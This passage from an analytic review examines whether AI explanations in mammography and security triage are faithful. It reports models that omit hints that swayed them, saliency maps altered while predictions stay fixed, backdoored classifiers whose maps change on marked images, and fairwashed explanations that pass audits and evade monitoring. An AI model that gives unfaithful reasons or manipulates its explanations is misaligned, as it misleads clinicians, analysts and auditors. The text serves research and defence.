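In one test, 1,000 scans came with a hint such as "I think the scan shows arterial wall calcification", which was sometimes true and sometimes false. CT-Chat, which writes a report in one step, never mentioned a hint that had changed its findings. RadAgent, which works through a checklist with specialised tools and records each step, mentioned the hint in 37.0% of such cases. It also kept 83.7% of its correct findings when the hint was wrong, compared with 58.9% for CT-Chat.

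The comparison favours RadAgent because CT-Chat produces only a standard radiology report, which has no natural place to mention a hint. Even so, RadAgent's full record contained no acknowledgement in nearly two thirds of the cases where a hint had swayed it. Roschewitz and colleagues treat the 37.0% acknowledgement rate as an upper bound because the language model they used to label acknowledgements made some mistakes.

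A model may also make little use of the scan when it writes a report. *Longitudinal Report Generation for Multimodal Brain MRI* (2026) studies a model that receives a patient's earlier report along with the new images. The researchers measure how much the model uses the images by replacing them with another patient's. They also present the two scans in reverse order, which should change "the lesion has grown" to "the lesion has shrunk" if the model is using them. Training designed to discourage copying from the earlier report increased the measured effect of the images by about 47%.

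Many other evaluations use "faithfulness" to mean something other than whether the stated reasons contributed to the answer. In *UR²-MLLM* (2026), a language model scores a system's reasoning by comparing it with the radiologist's report, which measures whether the reasoning is correct. *Evaluating ChatGPT on Medical Information Extraction Tasks* (2026) counts an explanation as faithful if it is true to the input text, and reports rates of 91% to 96%. A correct statement could pass either test even if it played no part in the answer. The developer of Harrison.Rad 1.5, a model that drafts radiology reports, describes its explanation methods in the *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) as exploratory and not yet validated. Adding a heatmap to the text doesn't solve the problem, since Sadanandan and Behzadan found in *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) that heatmaps from such models were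 also unfaithful.

### Models that triage alerts and explain malware

Security researchers have mostly tested whether the verdict or the reason is correct. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tests how accurately four models sort 135 alerts into real and false ones. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) also examines the models' reasons. A language model compared these with descriptions of the actual attacks and gave them average scores between 3.79 and 4.64 out of 5, depending on the task. Two of the researchers checked the scoring by rating 30 of the explanations themselves. The scores cover only explanations of malicious activity that the models had correctly flagged, so they don't show how convincing the reasons for false alarms were.

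*Is "Knowing It's Malicious Enough?"* (2025) checks models' claims about malware against its code and expert reports. Seven models had persistent difficulty linking their claims to the right evidence and describing how the steps of an attack fit together.

Tests that change one fact to check a language model's stated reasons are hard to find in cyber security, though they should be easier to run there than in medicine. A researcher could replace a program's digital signature with an invalid one, leave the rest of the evidence unchanged, and check whether the verdict changes and whether the model's original reason mentioned the signature.

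### Reasons as claims to check

Some researchers argue that a reason can be useful regardless of what produced it. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that an explanation improves people's decisions to the extent that it lets them verify the model's answer. A person can check a computer's route through a maze much faster than she can find one herself, and she doesn't need to know how the computer found it. Similarly, if a model reports a mass with irregular edges in the upper left breast, a radiologist can look there and check whether the mass exists.

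Developers are building models that make such checks easier. *S-Chain* (Le-Duc, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) provides 12,000 medical images in which experts linked each step of reasoning to a marked region. *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026) presents a system that stores the image region behind each intermediate claim. In one case, the system reported a mildly enlarged heart that the radiologist's report did not mention. A reviewer could trace the claim to an earlier step and inspect the heart outline stored with it.

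Statements about left, right and relative position need particular care. The general-purpose models in *Your other Left!* (2025) did no better than chance at judging the relative positions of structures in unmarked CT slices. Automatic checkers can make similar mistakes. The checker in *MedGround* (2026) rejected correct statements until its instructions explained that the patient's right side appears on the left of a chest X-ray.

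In *MARS*, Choi (2026) goes further and makes the verdict depend on the claims. A language model lists claims about a file, each with a category and a severity from 1 to 5, and a fixed formula adds up their points. For example, suspicious use of system functions at severity 4 adds 2.75 points, a sign that the program restarts itself at severity 3 adds 2.0, and a trusted signature at severity 3 subtracts 1.5. The total of 3.25 triggers an alert with one of the models, for which the threshold is 3.025. If the analyst finds that the program does not restart itself, the total drops to 1.25 and the alert disappears. She can tell exactly how each claim affected the verdict, but not why the model made that claim.

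This transparency reduced accuracy. On 1,195 files, all six language models were 3.7 to 20.9 percentage points more accurate when they gave a verdict directly. When Choi hid certain indicators from the evidence, missed malware also increased more with the claims-based method than with direct verdicts. Choi set the points by hand, and a better formula might narrow the gap. No experts checked whether the claims were true, and the study did not measure whether the claims helped analysts.

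Checking claims works best for deciding whether a particular answer is right. It does not reveal what the reason leaves out. In the invented patient note, the doctor could confirm that the woman has nipple discharge and still not learn that the advice depended on her age. Predicting how the model will treat the next patient, or auditing it for shortcuts, therefore requires faithful reasons. Claims that something is absent also take a lot of work to check. A radiologist has to search the whole mammogram to confirm "no suspicious calcifications".

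An analyst with thousands of alerts a week may not have time to check even the claims that are easy to check. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) describes a triage system in which one language model classifies an alert, another challenges the classification, and a third weighs their arguments and decides. Its instructions warn against dismissing an alert merely because a search found no other signs of an attack. But a verdict of "false positive" closes the alert, so a person may never read the reason.

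## Altered explanations: what experiments show and what is at stake

In the tests described so far, explanations went wrong by accident. Someone can also alter an explanation deliberately while leaving the classification unchanged. A person with access to a mammogram or a file before it reaches the classifier can alter the explanation of that one case. A person who trains or supplies the classifier can alter the explanations of every case it will handle by changing the model before delivery.

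Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, surveyed more than 50 papers on such attacks and wrote both cases in one notation. Let f be the classifier and g(f, x) the explanation of its output for an input x. Changing the input from x to x′ succeeds if

f(x′) ≈ f(x), but g(f, x′) ≠ g(f, x)

Changing the model from f to f′ succeeds if, for the inputs that matter,

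f′(x) ≈ f(x), but g(f′, x) ≠ g(f, x)

The difference matters to anyone who investigates afterwards. When an image was altered, a hospital can compare it with an untouched copy, if it kept one. When the model was altered, every image is genuine, and the investigator would need an untampered version of the model, which the buyer never had. The survey also covers mixed cases, in which a tampered model gives false explanations only for inputs that carry a particular mark.

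### Changing the image

Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, tested whether saliency maps still correspond to a classifier's output when someone alters the image slightly. They used 191,229 chest radiographs from a public collection, nearly all of them to train and tune two networks to recognise five conditions, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. They then tested seven kinds of map, including Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and XRAI, on the remaining 202 images.

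The team tested whether the map changes when the output changes, and whether it stays the same when the output does. For the first test, they looked for tiny changes to each image that reversed the classification but left the map as it was. For the second, they looked for changes that left the output as it was but moved the map to a square in the top right corner of the image.

| Aim of the change | AUC before | AUC after | Similarity to the original map | Prediction-saliency correlation |
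|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the output, keep the map | 0.88 | 0.01–0.05 | 0.76–0.88 | 0.02–0.26 |
| Keep the output, move the map | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.32–0.54 | 0.01–0.13 |

The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random patient with the disease gets a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5, so a value of 0.01 means that, with the altered images, the patient with the disease got the lower score in nearly every comparison. Similarity again means structural similarity. The ranges cover both networks and all seven kinds of map.

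In one example from the first half, the network's estimated probability that a patient had a partly collapsed lung fell from 67.1% to 2%, yet the maps looked much the same. A radiologist could not have told from the maps that the output had reversed.

Only the second half concerns altered explanations as defined here. Each of the seven kinds of map ended up more like the corner square than like its own original. Grad-CAM's maps were the hardest to steer toward the square, with a similarity of 0.65 to it, compared with up to 0.94 for the gradient map. But they also changed the most from their originals (similarity 0.32), so being harder to steer did not keep them accurate.

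Zhang and colleagues summarize each half with the prediction-saliency correlation. They measure how much the output and the map change for every altered image, then calculate the correlation between the two changes across the images. Suppose the outputs of four images change by 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. If their maps change by 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20, the correlation is 1. If the maps change by 0.10, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.10, it is 0. The team considers a correlation above 0.5 high. They report maxima of 0.25 for the first half (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.38) and 0.12 for the second (0 to 0.25), although their detailed results include slightly higher values of 0.26 and 0.13.

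These low correlations are less informative than they look, because a correlation ignores the size of the changes. If outputs changed by 0.001, 0.002, 0.003 and 0.004 while maps changed by 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the coefficient would be 1, even though the maps had changed a lot and the outputs hardly at all. The AUC and the similarity scores are better evidence. They show that the maps can change substantially while the output barely changes, and vice versa. They do not show how often this happens on ordinary radiographs, because the team searched for images on which it would.

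The corner square also limits what we can conclude about harm from the result. Doctors don't look for an enlarged heart in the top right corner of a radiograph, so a map that highlights that corner looks broken. It might make a doctor distrust a correct flag, but it would not direct her to a wrong place that looked convincing. Zhang and colleagues did not test maps that highlighted a plausible but healthy part of the lung.

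They did test a research prototype from a commercial supplier, whose internals they could not see. They used three classifiers of their own to alter images, then ran the prototype on those images. Its AUC fell by 8.6% on average across four conditions, while its maps stayed very similar to the originals (similarity above 0.88). So a change developed on one model can also affect another that the attacker has never inspected.

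This part of the study covers only the first half, though. The team did not try to change the prototype's maps while keeping its output the same, so their remark that those maps may not be robust goes beyond the evidence. The fall in AUC was also modest, so the prototype's output probably changed little for many of the images, and in those cases the maps should change little too.

Two radiologists who co-wrote the study, one with 15 years of experience in chest imaging and the other with two, tried to spot the altered image in 270 pairs, each containing an original and its altered version. They had first practised on 150 labelled pairs. The more experienced radiologist identified the altered image in 44.8% of pairs and the other in 23.3%.

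Zhang and colleagues conclude that the changes are hard to see and suggest that experience may help. But a person who saw no difference and guessed would score about 50%, give or take 3 points. The first reader did slightly worse than that. The second did far worse than guessing would explain, which suggests that this reader either left many pairs unanswered or saw a difference but consistently mistook the altered image for the original. The safe conclusion is that neither could reliably say which image was altered. The task would be harder in a clinic, where a reader has no original for comparison.

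Explanations of newer image models can be altered in the same way. In *EXIAA*, Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025) changed explanations for everyday photographs without access to the model's internals. The explanations changed more on a transformer, the newer of the two network designs they tested. In *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, Babadi and Karimipour (2026) altered the explanation maps of models that match images with text. The most highlighted areas then overlapped the original ones by 0.45 to 0.87, while no class probability changed by more than 0.004.

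There is much less evidence from cyber security. Babadi and Karimipour mention a 2020 study by Kuppa and Le-Khac of attacks on LIME and SHAP in security settings, and Warnecke and colleagues knew of published attacks on five of their six methods. But most demonstrations use images, which are easier to alter than programs. A radiograph remains a radiograph after slight changes to a million pixels, whereas many small changes to a program stop it from running. However, a malware author writes the file and can alter it without a break-in, while someone who wants to alter a mammogram must first get into the hospital's systems.

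### Deliberate changes and ordinary noise

Medical images also change for ordinary reasons. Hospitals compress files, scanners differ in contrast, and electronics add grainy "speckle" noise. If these changes alter an explanation map as much as an attacker can, a hospital faces much of the same risk even without an attack.

Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, compared the two on photographs of skin lesions, scans of the retina and children's chest X-rays. They tested ten explanation methods on eight networks, half of them transformers. The figures below are for skin lesions and measure how similar the explanation maps are before and after each change.

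| Explanation method and network | Deliberate change | Lower contrast | JPEG compression | Speckle noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++, convolutional network (ResNet-50) | 0.53 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| SmoothGrad, same network | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| AttnLRP, transformer (ViT) | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| LibraGrad, same transformer | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.45 |

The deliberate change damaged Grad-CAM++'s maps much more than any of the ordinary changes did. For AttnLRP and LibraGrad, two methods for explaining transformers, compression changed the maps more than the deliberate change did. SmoothGrad scored about the same in every column, which may partly reflect its own random noise, since two runs on the same unaltered image can also differ.

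Compression and speckle noise also lowered the classifiers' accuracy. The convolutional network's accuracy fell from 91% to 77% with compression and to 73% with speckle, and the transformer's fell from 93% to 80% and 79%, respectively. A map ought to change when the classification changes, so some of the change in those two columns would occur even if the explanations were faithful. This does not apply to the deliberate changes, which had to leave the classification the same.

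Lower contrast gives the fairer comparison because it barely affected accuracy. It hardly changed Grad-CAM++'s maps on the convolutional network in the table. But on ConvNeXt, a more recent network, it reduced the similarity of Grad-CAM's maps to 0.60 even though accuracy stayed at 93%.

Deliberate changes therefore aren't always worse than ordinary ones, but an attacker can choose which image to change and how. Noise affects all images alike and is no more likely to hit the place that would mislead a doctor most. A map that has moved gives investigators only weak evidence of tampering, because compression might have moved it.

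On retinal scans, AttnLRP's maps kept a similarity of 0.96 or more on all four transformers despite deliberate attempts to alter them. A stronger search might have changed them more, but the result suggests that some explanations are harder to alter than others.

### Changing the model before delivery

A person who controls the model can alter its explanations without changing any images, as Anders and colleagues did. Two years later, Fang and Choromanska (2022) tampered with chest X-ray classifiers in *Backdoor Attacks on the DNN Interpretation System*. The classifiers' AUC on ordinary radiographs was 0.84 before the tampering and between 0.82 and 0.84 afterward. Their explanation maps changed as intended on 63% to 99% of the images that carried a particular visual mark.

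More than 90% of the maps remained correct on unmarked radiographs. A hospital testing such a product on its own ordinary images would therefore find good accuracy and sensible maps, and would discover the tampering only if those images included a marked one.

Explanations of models that classify lists of features can also be altered. According to Babadi and Karimipour, Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that someone who controls a model can control the explanations that LIME and SHAP produce for it. This allows "fairwashing", or making a biased model appear fair. Security products often use these two methods to explain their flags, so this finding is more relevant to them than the work on images.

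Changing the model takes more access at the start than changing a single input, but the change then works at every customer.

### A correct alarm dismissed

None of these experiments measured harm to a patient or a company. A worked example of the screening process, using invented numbers, can show how harm could arise and how large it might be.

Suppose 10,000 women attend screening and 60 have cancer, about the rate in the German study. The software flags 50 of the 60. In 30 of those cases, readers can find the tumour whatever the map shows. In the other 20, they rely on the map to decide whether to act on the flag. If someone alters the maps to point to healthy tissue, and this leads readers to dismiss 30% of those 20 flags when they would otherwise have accepted them, six women with cancer go home undiagnosed.

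The software's measured sensitivity, the share of cancers it flags, is still 50/60, or 83%, but the share of cancers that were flagged and acted on has fallen to 44/60, or 73%. When the six cancers are found later, the records will show that the software flagged all of them, so an inquiry would probably conclude that the software had worked and the readers had made a mistake.

The loss is the number of flagged cancers, times the share for which readers depend on the map, times the share of extra dismissals: 50 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 6 cancers. Nobody has measured either share in screening, and the result varies widely with them.

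| Flagged cancers for which readers depend on the map | 5% extra dismissals | 30% extra dismissals | 60% extra dismissals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 50 | 0.25 lost | 1.5 lost | 3 lost |
| 20 of 50 | 1 lost | 6 lost | 12 lost |
| 40 of 50 | 2 lost | 12 lost | 24 lost |

The measured sensitivity is 83% in every cell. The Aberdeen readers attributed more than a third of their dismissals to what they saw inside the outline, which is close to the 40% assumed here. But almost all of the women in those cases had no known cancer, so this is weak evidence of how readers treat a flag on a real tumour. A second reader who does not see the map would also catch some of the dismissed cancers. If she caught half, three would be lost instead of six.

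Altered maps could also cause unnecessary recalls. If a map highlighted a more worrying spot in a healthy breast, readers could recall the patient over a flag they would otherwise have dismissed.

### The wrong site examined

Even if the reader accepts the flag, the map may lead the clinic to test the wrong part of the breast. Suppose 10 of the 44 women recalled with cancer have altered maps, and for 4 of these 10 the clinic limits its ultrasound to the marked region. The clinic then examines healthy tissue in those four women. If it finds nothing and stops there, they go home with a normal result, which may reassure them and their doctors more than a dismissed flag would have. They might then ignore a lump they would otherwise have reported.

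Repetto and colleagues give the example of an unstable explanation that could lead a doctor to choose the wrong biopsy site. In breast screening, it seems less likely to misdirect a biopsy than an ultrasound, because the clinic has new images by the time of the biopsy. The risk is greater where a doctor has only a single image, such as a photograph of a large skin lesion, and uses the explanation map to choose where to cut. Much of the risk depends on local practice, since a misplaced mark has little effect in a clinic that always re-examines the whole breast.

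### The wrong process blocked

In a security centre, the first danger is also a dismissed alarm, and averages understate how serious that can be. If a centre received 17,000 alerts a week and 0.01% of them were linked to real attacks, that would be about two alerts. One altered explanation that persuaded an analyst to close either of them could hide half of that week's real attacks.

The second danger is blocking the wrong thing. An analyst who stops a harmless update service may notice her mistake when the alert returns, but she won't have that chance if software acts on explanations without her.

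xNIDS, a research system for explaining network intrusion alerts, goes in that direction by turning explanations into blocking rules. If an alert's explanation gives most of the credit to traffic from one address on one channel, a rule can cut off that traffic. The benefit is speed, and also precision, because the rule can spare the rest of the network. But a system that works like this puts the explanation's errors straight into effect.

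Suppose a detector correctly flags 100 hostile connections in a day, but someone has altered the explanations for 20 of them to point to features of the company's normal backup traffic. The system then writes 20 rules that block backup traffic, and the 20 hostile connections continue. If each wrong rule cuts off 50 harmless connections, the company loses 1,000 harmless connections. The detection rate is still 100 out of 100. These numbers are invented and do not describe how xNIDS performs.

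Some attackers' only goal would be to get the backups blocked. If automatic blocking keeps cutting off a company's own services, the company may also turn it off, which would help the next attacker.

### A flawed model passed at audit

The largest harm could come before a product is used on any patient. The classifier in an earlier example relies on a label printed by one hospital. Suppose a buyer inspects 100 of its maps and will reject the product if more than five highlight anything outside the breast. Accurate maps would highlight the label in 40 cases, so the buyer would reject it. If the supplier has altered the model so that its maps always highlight dense tissue or a lump, all 100 look sensible and the product passes.

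The buyer's images do not carry the label, so the software flags only 36 of every 60 cancers in them instead of 50, leaving 14 more women with an unflagged cancer. Unlike the six dismissed alarms, these misses lower the measured sensitivity. But missed cancers take time to surface, and until they do, the hospital has reassuring maps and no reason to look further.

An audit that tested the classifier on images without the label would have caught the problem, whatever the maps showed. The altered maps do harm only if the buyer accepts them in place of such a test.

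### Why not alter the diagnosis instead?

One objection is that someone who can alter a mammogram could change the diagnosis itself, and so would have little reason to alter the explanation map instead.

In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) trained a breast cancer classifier on mammograms from 1,284 women and used an image generator to remove cancerous tissue from test images or add it to them. The falsified images reversed the classifier's answer in 69.1% of the cases it had got right (251 of 363). Removing cancerous tissue was especially effective, changing the answer to negative in 42 of 44 cases.

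Five breast radiologists then tried to tell real images from falsified ones, and identified between 29% and 71% of the fakes. In one session they studied 100 real images side by side with their falsified versions. Afterwards, two of the five were significantly worse at recognising real images than before. They did not diagnose the images, so it's unclear how many cancers they would have missed.

The objection is right for attacks on a single patient. An attacker who wants one woman's cancer missed does better to remove the tumour from the image, because that deceives the classifier and possibly the readers too. Altering the map instead leaves the tumour visible, and the flag still prompts someone to look for it.

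A subtler direct attack adds invisible noise to the image to reverse the classifier's output. Zhou and colleagues point out that the image still looks the same to a radiologist, so she may notice that the output doesn't fit what she sees. She could check an altered explanation in the same way, but a badly placed mark on a correctly flagged image looks like an everyday display fault, whereas calling a visible tumour clear is an obvious error.

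Altering explanations becomes more attractive than altering predictions when an attacker wants to affect many cases and stay unnoticed. Babadi and Karimipour note that standard monitoring tracks a model's predictions but not its explanations. In the invented example, suppressing the flags on six cancers would lower the software's measured sensitivity from 83% to 73%. Altering the explanations so that readers dismiss the same six flags would leave the measured sensitivity unchanged, so no alarm tied to the software's performance would go off.

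This reply has limits, because output monitoring would catch a direct attack only if it were large or lasted a long time. With only 60 cancers, a fall of ten percentage points is about twice the standard error, so a hospital might put it down to chance. The altered maps are also inefficient, since the attacker had to mislead readers about 20 cancers to make them miss six. A hospital that compared the software's flags with its readers' decisions might also notice that the readers were dismissing more flags.

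Suppliers are a better answer to the objection, because they sell accuracy and so don't want to change the diagnosis. A supplier whose product is accurate on the test images but relies on a shortcut has a reason to leave the classifications alone and make the explanations look sound. Baniecki and Biecek list audits among the settings where manipulated explanations mislead people about how a model behaves. The supplier doesn't have to break into a system, and the deception need not be fully deliberate. A developer who tries several explanation methods and ships the one with the most convincing maps gets part of the same effect without altering anything.

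A malware author comes somewhere in between. The author would most like the classifier to call the file harmless, because then no alert appears. The next best result is an alert with a dull explanation, because an analyst with thousands of other alerts may close it. Shifting the input in a direction that changes the explanation usually leaves the score almost unchanged, as the geometry of gradients suggests, so the author might still be able to change the explanation of a file that is too suspicious to pass.

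### Real cases

None of the studies described here documents a real case of someone altering an explanation to mislead a clinician or a security analyst. The attacks that Baniecki and Biecek classify come from research papers, and Babadi and Karimipour use a hypothetical pneumonia patient to illustrate the danger. Zhou and colleagues made their falsified mammograms for an experiment.

The lack of known cases is some evidence that attackers have found easier methods, which is probably true of outsiders, but it is weaker evidence about suppliers. An altered explanation leaves the classification correct, so it triggers no error report, and the person who acted on it appears to have made the mistake. To find a case, someone would have to suspect the explanation and then compare it with one from an unaltered model.

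## Defences and how far they hold

A defence may keep explanations steady under compression and scanner noise, or undo an attack designed without it in mind, and still fail against an attacker who knows about it. Unlike noise, such an attacker can search for a change that gets past the defence. Testing for this means letting the attacker target the defended explanation, which researchers don't always do.

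### Smoothing the explanation

Gradient explanations jump at kinks such as the one in g = max(x₁, x₂), and the curvature bound suggests rounding the kinks off. Dombrowski and colleagues do this for the explanation only. The original network still classifies the image, while a copy with rounded units supplies the map. In the max example, the rounded function is

g_β = x₂ + (1/β) log(1 + e^(β(x₁ − x₂)))

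Its gradient gives x₁ a credit of 1/(1 + e^(−β(x₁ − x₂))) and x₂ the rest.

| Function | Credit to x₁ at (1.01, 1.00) | Credit to x₁ at (1.00, 1.01) | Credit to x₁ at (1.01, 0.20) | Score at (1.01, 1.00) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.01 |
| β = 100 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 1.000 | 1.013 |
| β = 10 | 0.525 | 0.475 | 1.000 | 1.074 |
| β = 1 | 0.5025 | 0.4975 | 0.692 | 1.698 |

At β = 100, the credit still changes sharply between two nearly identical inputs. At β = 1, it barely changes, but the rounded score is about 1.70 when the classifier's score is 1.01, so the stable explanation describes a different function from the one that made the decision. It also gives x₂ 31% of the credit at (1.01, 0.20), where small changes to x₂ don't affect the classifier's score.

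A β of 10 does well in every column, but this example has only one kink. A deep network has many kinks at different scales, and a single β must work for all of them. Dombrowski and colleagues found that a β around 1 worked well for their image networks. The numbers inside those networks probably differ in scale from the ones here, so their β of 1 is not comparable with the β of 1 in the table.

The rounded credit to x₁ is the probability that x₁ is still larger than x₂ after random noise (of a particular bell-like shape) shifts the difference between them. At β = 100 the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.02. At β = 1 it is about 1.8, which is larger than the features themselves, so the explanation averages over inputs that have little in common with the one being explained.

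Dombrowski and colleagues prove a similar link between rounding and SmoothGrad's averaging over noisy copies, but only for a one-layer network. In deeper networks the two only look alike. Rounding takes less computation because it needs one pass through the network, while SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50.

The team first tested images altered by an attacker who did not know about the smoothing. Lowering β restored the original maps for every explanation method the team tried. When the team then aimed the attack directly at the smoothed maps, the maps still changed, but they resembled the attacker's target much less than before. Smoothing therefore gives partial protection even against an attacker who knows about it.

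One noisy copy that produces an extreme map can also distort an average. Gan, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *Is your explanation stable?*, use the median instead and attach a confidence interval to each feature's credit. Their test counts how many noisy copies give a feature more credit than a threshold. If the true median were at or below the threshold, each copy would have at most a 50% chance of exceeding it. The chance that nine or more out of ten copies exceed it would then be at most 11 in 1,024, so a count of nine is good evidence that the feature matters.

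This would help an analyst whose explanation tool gives a different list on every run. But the interval accounts only for the randomness of the copies. If a malware author has already changed the file, the copies are made from the changed version, and the interval can be narrow even though the answer is wrong. Gan and colleagues report that their method also helps against attackers who design their attacks to defeat it, but the stated confidence level does not cover those attacks. Noisy copies also suit images better than files, because adding noise to a yes/no feature such as a permission gives a value that no real app could have.

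### Training the model to keep its maps steady

Retraining changes the classifier itself, so the map remains the gradient of the model that makes the decision. The usual method is adversarial training. At each step, the computer searches for the small change to an image that does the most damage, then adjusts the model to withstand it. This protects the classification, and a variant called attribution training also protects the map.

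Singh, Kumari and colleagues (2019), in *Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment*, train the map to resemble the image. Their reason is the inequality

‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖ ≤ 2 max ‖g(x + δ′) − (x + δ′)‖ + ε

Here g is the gradient map for the correct class, and δ and δ′ are changes no larger than ε. If the map always looks like the image, two nearly identical images must have nearly identical maps. The training penalty is log(1 + e^(d − d*)), where d is one minus the cosine similarity between the image and the correct class's map, and d* is the same measure for the strongest rival class's map. The penalty is 0.47 when d is 0.4 and d* is 0.9, and rises to 0.97 when the two values are swapped.

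*Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness* (Sarkar, Sarkar and Balasubramanian, 2020) uses two penalties. The first concentrates the correct class's credit on a few pixels and spreads the rival class's credit evenly. The second is high when an important pixel loses credit. It is 0.1 for a fall from 0.5 to 0.4, 0.05 for a rise from 0.5 to 0.6, and only 0.002 for a rise from 0.02 to 0.12.

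The table gives the share of the most important pixels that stayed in the top group after an attack on the explanation.

| Study and images | Overlap, ordinary training | Overlap, attribution training | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, attribution training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh, CIFAR-10 photographs | 40.3% | 92.9% | 95.3% | 89.8% |
| Singh, house numbers | 60.4% | 61.4% | 95.7% | 95.5% |
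| Singh, flowers | 38.2% | 79.8% | 93.9% | 93.2% |
| Sarkar, flowers, smaller network | 8.1% | 69.5% | 86.8% | 83.1% |
| Sarkar, flowers, larger network | 38.2% | 95.5% | 93.9% | 90.3% |

The gains are mostly large, but Singh's method barely improved the overlap on house numbers. The defences can also make a model much less accurate. On CIFAR-10, the error rate rose from 4.7% to 10.2%, which a screening programme would be unlikely to accept in exchange for a steadier map. Sarkar and colleagues aimed their attacks at each retrained model, so their figures are some evidence of how the defences hold against an informed opponent, though only one who uses that kind of search.

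It is less clear whether the steadier maps are more faithful. Sarkar and colleagues object that Singh's method fails when the object is darker than its surroundings or when there are bright pixels elsewhere. Dense tissue and printed labels are both bright on a mammogram. Anders and colleagues proved that a model's gradient map can change without affecting its classifications of real images, so training might produce a picture-like map without changing what the model relies on.

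Sarkar's preference for concentrated maps is similarly unsuitable for a model that predicts future cancer from overall breast density. Sarkar and colleagues did ask ten people which of three methods produced the map that best matched the object, and their method got 70% of the votes on flowers, which shows that its maps are plausible.

Protecting the classification doesn't necessarily protect the explanation. Singh and colleagues show that, for any attribution whose shares add up to the score, the score can't change by more than the sum of the absolute changes in the shares. A steady map therefore guarantees a steady score, but the map can also change while the score stays the same. For example, shares of 0.5 and 0.2 can become 0.2 and 0.5, with the total still at 0.7. In their tests, ordinary adversarial training raised the overlap on CIFAR-10 from 40% to 69% but lowered it on house numbers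 from 60% to 40%.

### Maps that radiologists preferred

In *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021) tried ordinary adversarial training on chest radiographs, knee MRI and lung CT. Six radiologists rated the gradient maps of 100 images of each kind from 0 (the highlights had nothing to do with the disease) to 5 (they pointed to it unmistakably).

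| Training | Chest X-ray | Knee MRI | Lung CT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Adversarial | 2.20 | 0.74 | 2.32 |
| Adversarial, separate normalisation | 2.69 | 2.17 | 2.50 |

The improvement is clear, but even the best averages lie between "doubtful" and "definite partial" on the rating scale. Adding random noise to the training images was less effective than adversarial training. In a separate comparison on chest X-rays, one radiologist gave the noise-trained models 1.14 and 1.35, and the adversarially trained model 2.14.

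Plain adversarial training lowered accuracy on the small knee and lung datasets, and lowered it less on 191,027 chest radiographs. Han's team largely removed the loss by using separate settings for real images and deliberately altered ones in the network's normalisation layers, which rescale the values passing through it. On 22,433 radiographs from a different institution, the resulting model was still slightly worse than the ordinary one at recognising some conditions, such as an enlarged heart.

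Han and colleagues found that the model behaved very differently depending on which settings were active, and that it behaved more smoothly with the settings for altered images. A hospital using this remedy would have to choose the settings before knowing whether anyone had tampered with the image. It is unclear how much protection remains with the settings for real images.

The study also didn't test whether the preferred maps are hard to alter. The attacks tried to reverse the classification, and nobody tried to change the map while keeping the classification the same. Adversarial training may make such changes harder, because it reduces curvature and so limits how fast a gradient map can turn. But the radiologists rated how well the maps matched the disease, which is a test of plausibility. Han and colleagues say it is still unknown whether the maps improve diagnosis.

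### Certificates

An attack can fail because the attacker searched badly, so a failed attack does not prove that an explanation is robust. A certificate is meant to prove that no change up to a stated size can alter the explanation by more than a stated amount.

Wang and Kong (2024), in *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, average the map over all points within a distance r of the input. If the input moves slightly, the old and new regions overlap, and only the parts they do not share can change the average. The cosine similarity between the two averaged maps should then be at least

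T = ‖h‖ / √(‖h‖² + M²(V_U/V_S)²)

Here ‖h‖ is the length of the original averaged map and M is the greatest length any single map can have. V_S is the volume of one region, and V_U is the volume that belongs to only one of the two regions. If ‖h‖ and M are both 1 and V_U is half of V_S, T is 0.89.

Wang and Kong report average guarantees of only 0.17 to 0.30 for everyday photographs. Suppose a map gives all its credit to a tumour. A new map that gives 0.30 to the tumour and 0.95 to healthy tissue would have a similarity of 0.30 to the original, which satisfies even the highest of these guarantees. A guarantee about particular pixels would be more useful to a radiologist, for instance that the tumour will stay among the brightest 5%.

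The certified changes are also small. Wang and Kong measure the size of a change as the square root of the sum of the squared shifts in pixel values, and they consider sizes of 0.5, 1 and 2. With brightness running from 0 to 1, a change of size 2 spread evenly over a mammogram of six million pixels shifts each pixel by about 0.2 of a step on a 255-step scale. Shifting every pixel by one full step gives a size of 9.6, nearly five times the largest they consider. An ordinary difference in contrast between scanners could easily exceed that.

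For a malware classifier with yes/no features, a total of 2 corresponds to flipping four features, and a malware author can often add more than four. Averaging over a region around the file would again involve half-present permissions, so the method would need a different kind of noise for its result to be very meaningful.

The proof as stated also has a problem, because it requires only that the maps have a limited length. Suppose the two regions share half their volume. Every map is (0, 1) in the shared half, (1, 0) in the rest of the original region and (−1, 0) in the rest of the new one. The averaged maps are then (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), which have a similarity of 0, although the formula gives a lower bound of 0.58. A real network may never behave like this. Wang and Kong tried 200,000 attacked images of handwritten digits for each setting, and none broke the bound. The figures are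 therefore well-tested estimates, but a certificate should offer more than that.

The averaging itself can help modestly. When Wang and Kong directly attacked the averaged integrated gradients of an ordinary CIFAR-10 model, 53% of the top features remained among the top, compared with 47% without averaging. On a model already trained for steady attributions, averaging lowered the figure from 71% to 67%, so combining two defences is not always better than using one.

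### Models that are interpretable by design

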